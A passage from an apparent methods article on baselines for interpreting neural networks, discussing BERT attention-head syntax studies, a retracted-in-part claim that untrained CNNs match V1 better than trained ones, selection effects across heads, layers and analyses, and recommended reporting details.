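Studies of grammar in BERT have made the same kind of selection. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple classifier that links a word to the word it attends to most. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed offset, such as "the next word". The best head linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best offset. For nouns that modify other nouns, the figures were 70.4% and 70.2%. Selection could easily produce a difference that small, because they chose from 144 heads and presumably far fewer offsets. They also built a BERT with trained word and position vectors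 and random weights elsewhere, but used it only to test a probe that combined all the heads.

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) compares the best head for each relation in a larger BERT, which has 384 heads, with the best head chosen in the same way from a BERT with random weights. The table gives the accuracy of these heads in per cent for four of the 15 relations.

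| Relation | Best trained head | Most common offset | Best random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject and verb | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The random network is a weaker baseline than the fixed offset for 14 of the 15 relations. For adjectives, the trained head beats the random one by 73 points but the fixed offset by only 5. Training clearly produced that head, but much of what the head learned may be simply to attend to the next word. Comparing it only with the random network would have made it look like strong evidence of grammar.

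The last row shows the effect of selecting the best head. Clauses that serve as subjects are rare, and every score in that column of the original table is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests only 27 examples. If each random head were right 6% of the time, independently of the others, the best of 384 would typically get 6 of the 27 right, or 22%. The random network did score 22%, its highest score for any relation. A trained head with the same score would be no better than the best random head, even though it would be well above the average one.

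### When the analysis decides the winner

Testing more random networks would not have prevented a recent error about untrained networks and the brain. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) compared small convolutional networks with brain scans of three people. For every pair in a set of 720 photographs, it measured how differently a network responded to the two pictures and how differently V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responded to them. It then correlated the two lists of differences, a method called representational similarity analysis.

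Untrained networks had an average correlation of 0.053 with V1, compared with 0.022 for networks trained in the standard way. The standard deviation across the five networks of each kind was at most 0.006, so chance variation between networks does not explain the gap. The gap also remained after a correction for pixel similarity.

Leutenegger has since added a note to the paper saying that this result is not robust. The note cites a follow-up, first titled "Analysis choices decide whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1". The current version, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026), repeats the comparison with 36 combinations of three choices: how to rescale the network's responses, how to rescale the brain data and how to measure the difference between two responses. Some combinations are mathematically equivalent,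 leaving 28 distinct analyses. The table counts their outcomes for the original scans and for a second collection of scans from eight people, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). An analysis counts as unclear if its 95% interval includes zero.

| Brain data | Untrained ahead | Trained ahead | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, standard rescaling | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, no rescaling | 1 | 10 | 17 |

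The trained networks scored higher in both collections under a different method, which predicts the brain's responses from the network's. Leutenegger had specified this analysis in advance. It used five networks of each kind, which limits how low the p-value of a formal test can be. Five differences have 32 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, for a one-sided test and 0.0625 for a two-sided one.

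The follow-up traces most of the original result to a pattern of activity across V1 that was common to all the pictures. If the analysis leaves this pattern in, two pictures count as similar when both evoke it strongly. The comparison then mainly reflects how strongly V1 responds to each picture, which depends on contrast. This favoured the untrained networks, because their differences between pictures followed the networks' overall response strength more closely than the trained networks' did. In the NSD data without rescaling, the untrained networks led by 0.116, but they trailed by 0.009 when Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both the networks and the brain data.

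Simple image properties explain a good deal here too. In the original data, a single brightness value per picture matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a correlation of 0.054. In the analysis that predicts brain responses, maps of brightness and local contrast did better than every network in both collections.

Of 88 predictions that Leutenegger wrote down in advance, 24 failed. The untrained networks also still lead by 0.023 on the original scans when the analysis uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which ignores the common pattern. The follow-up does not explain this lead.

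Selecting layers by their scores could have made the original error worse. The main analysis compared V1 with the first layer of each network. Using the best-scoring layer instead would have raised the untrained score from 0.053 to 0.102 and left the trained score at 0.022.

The continuity index involves similar choices. A researcher can apply the floor of 1 before or after averaging across images, take the largest or the average attention from the neighbours, and compare the aligned and rotated scores by ratio or by difference. These choices give eight analyses, all of which can use the same saved attention weights. A trained head that beats the untrained maxima in all eight is much more convincing than one that does so only with a ratio floored on each image. If a researcher reports only the most favourable analysis, the baseline should also use the most favourable analysis for each untrained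 network.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison with untrained networks if the paper gives the following details:

- The number of untrained networks, the rule and weight spread used to draw them, and the number of trained networks.
- The spread of the untrained scores, ideally as one point per network, before any floor. In layers where every untrained head scores almost exactly 1, a trained score of 1.01 can be significant and still be too small to matter.
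- The selection rule, including how many heads, layers and analyses the researchers searched, and whether they ran the same search on each untrained network.
- The results for each layer, with layer 0 shown separately. An average over all 144 untrained heads would make the layer-0 baseline look much lower than it is.
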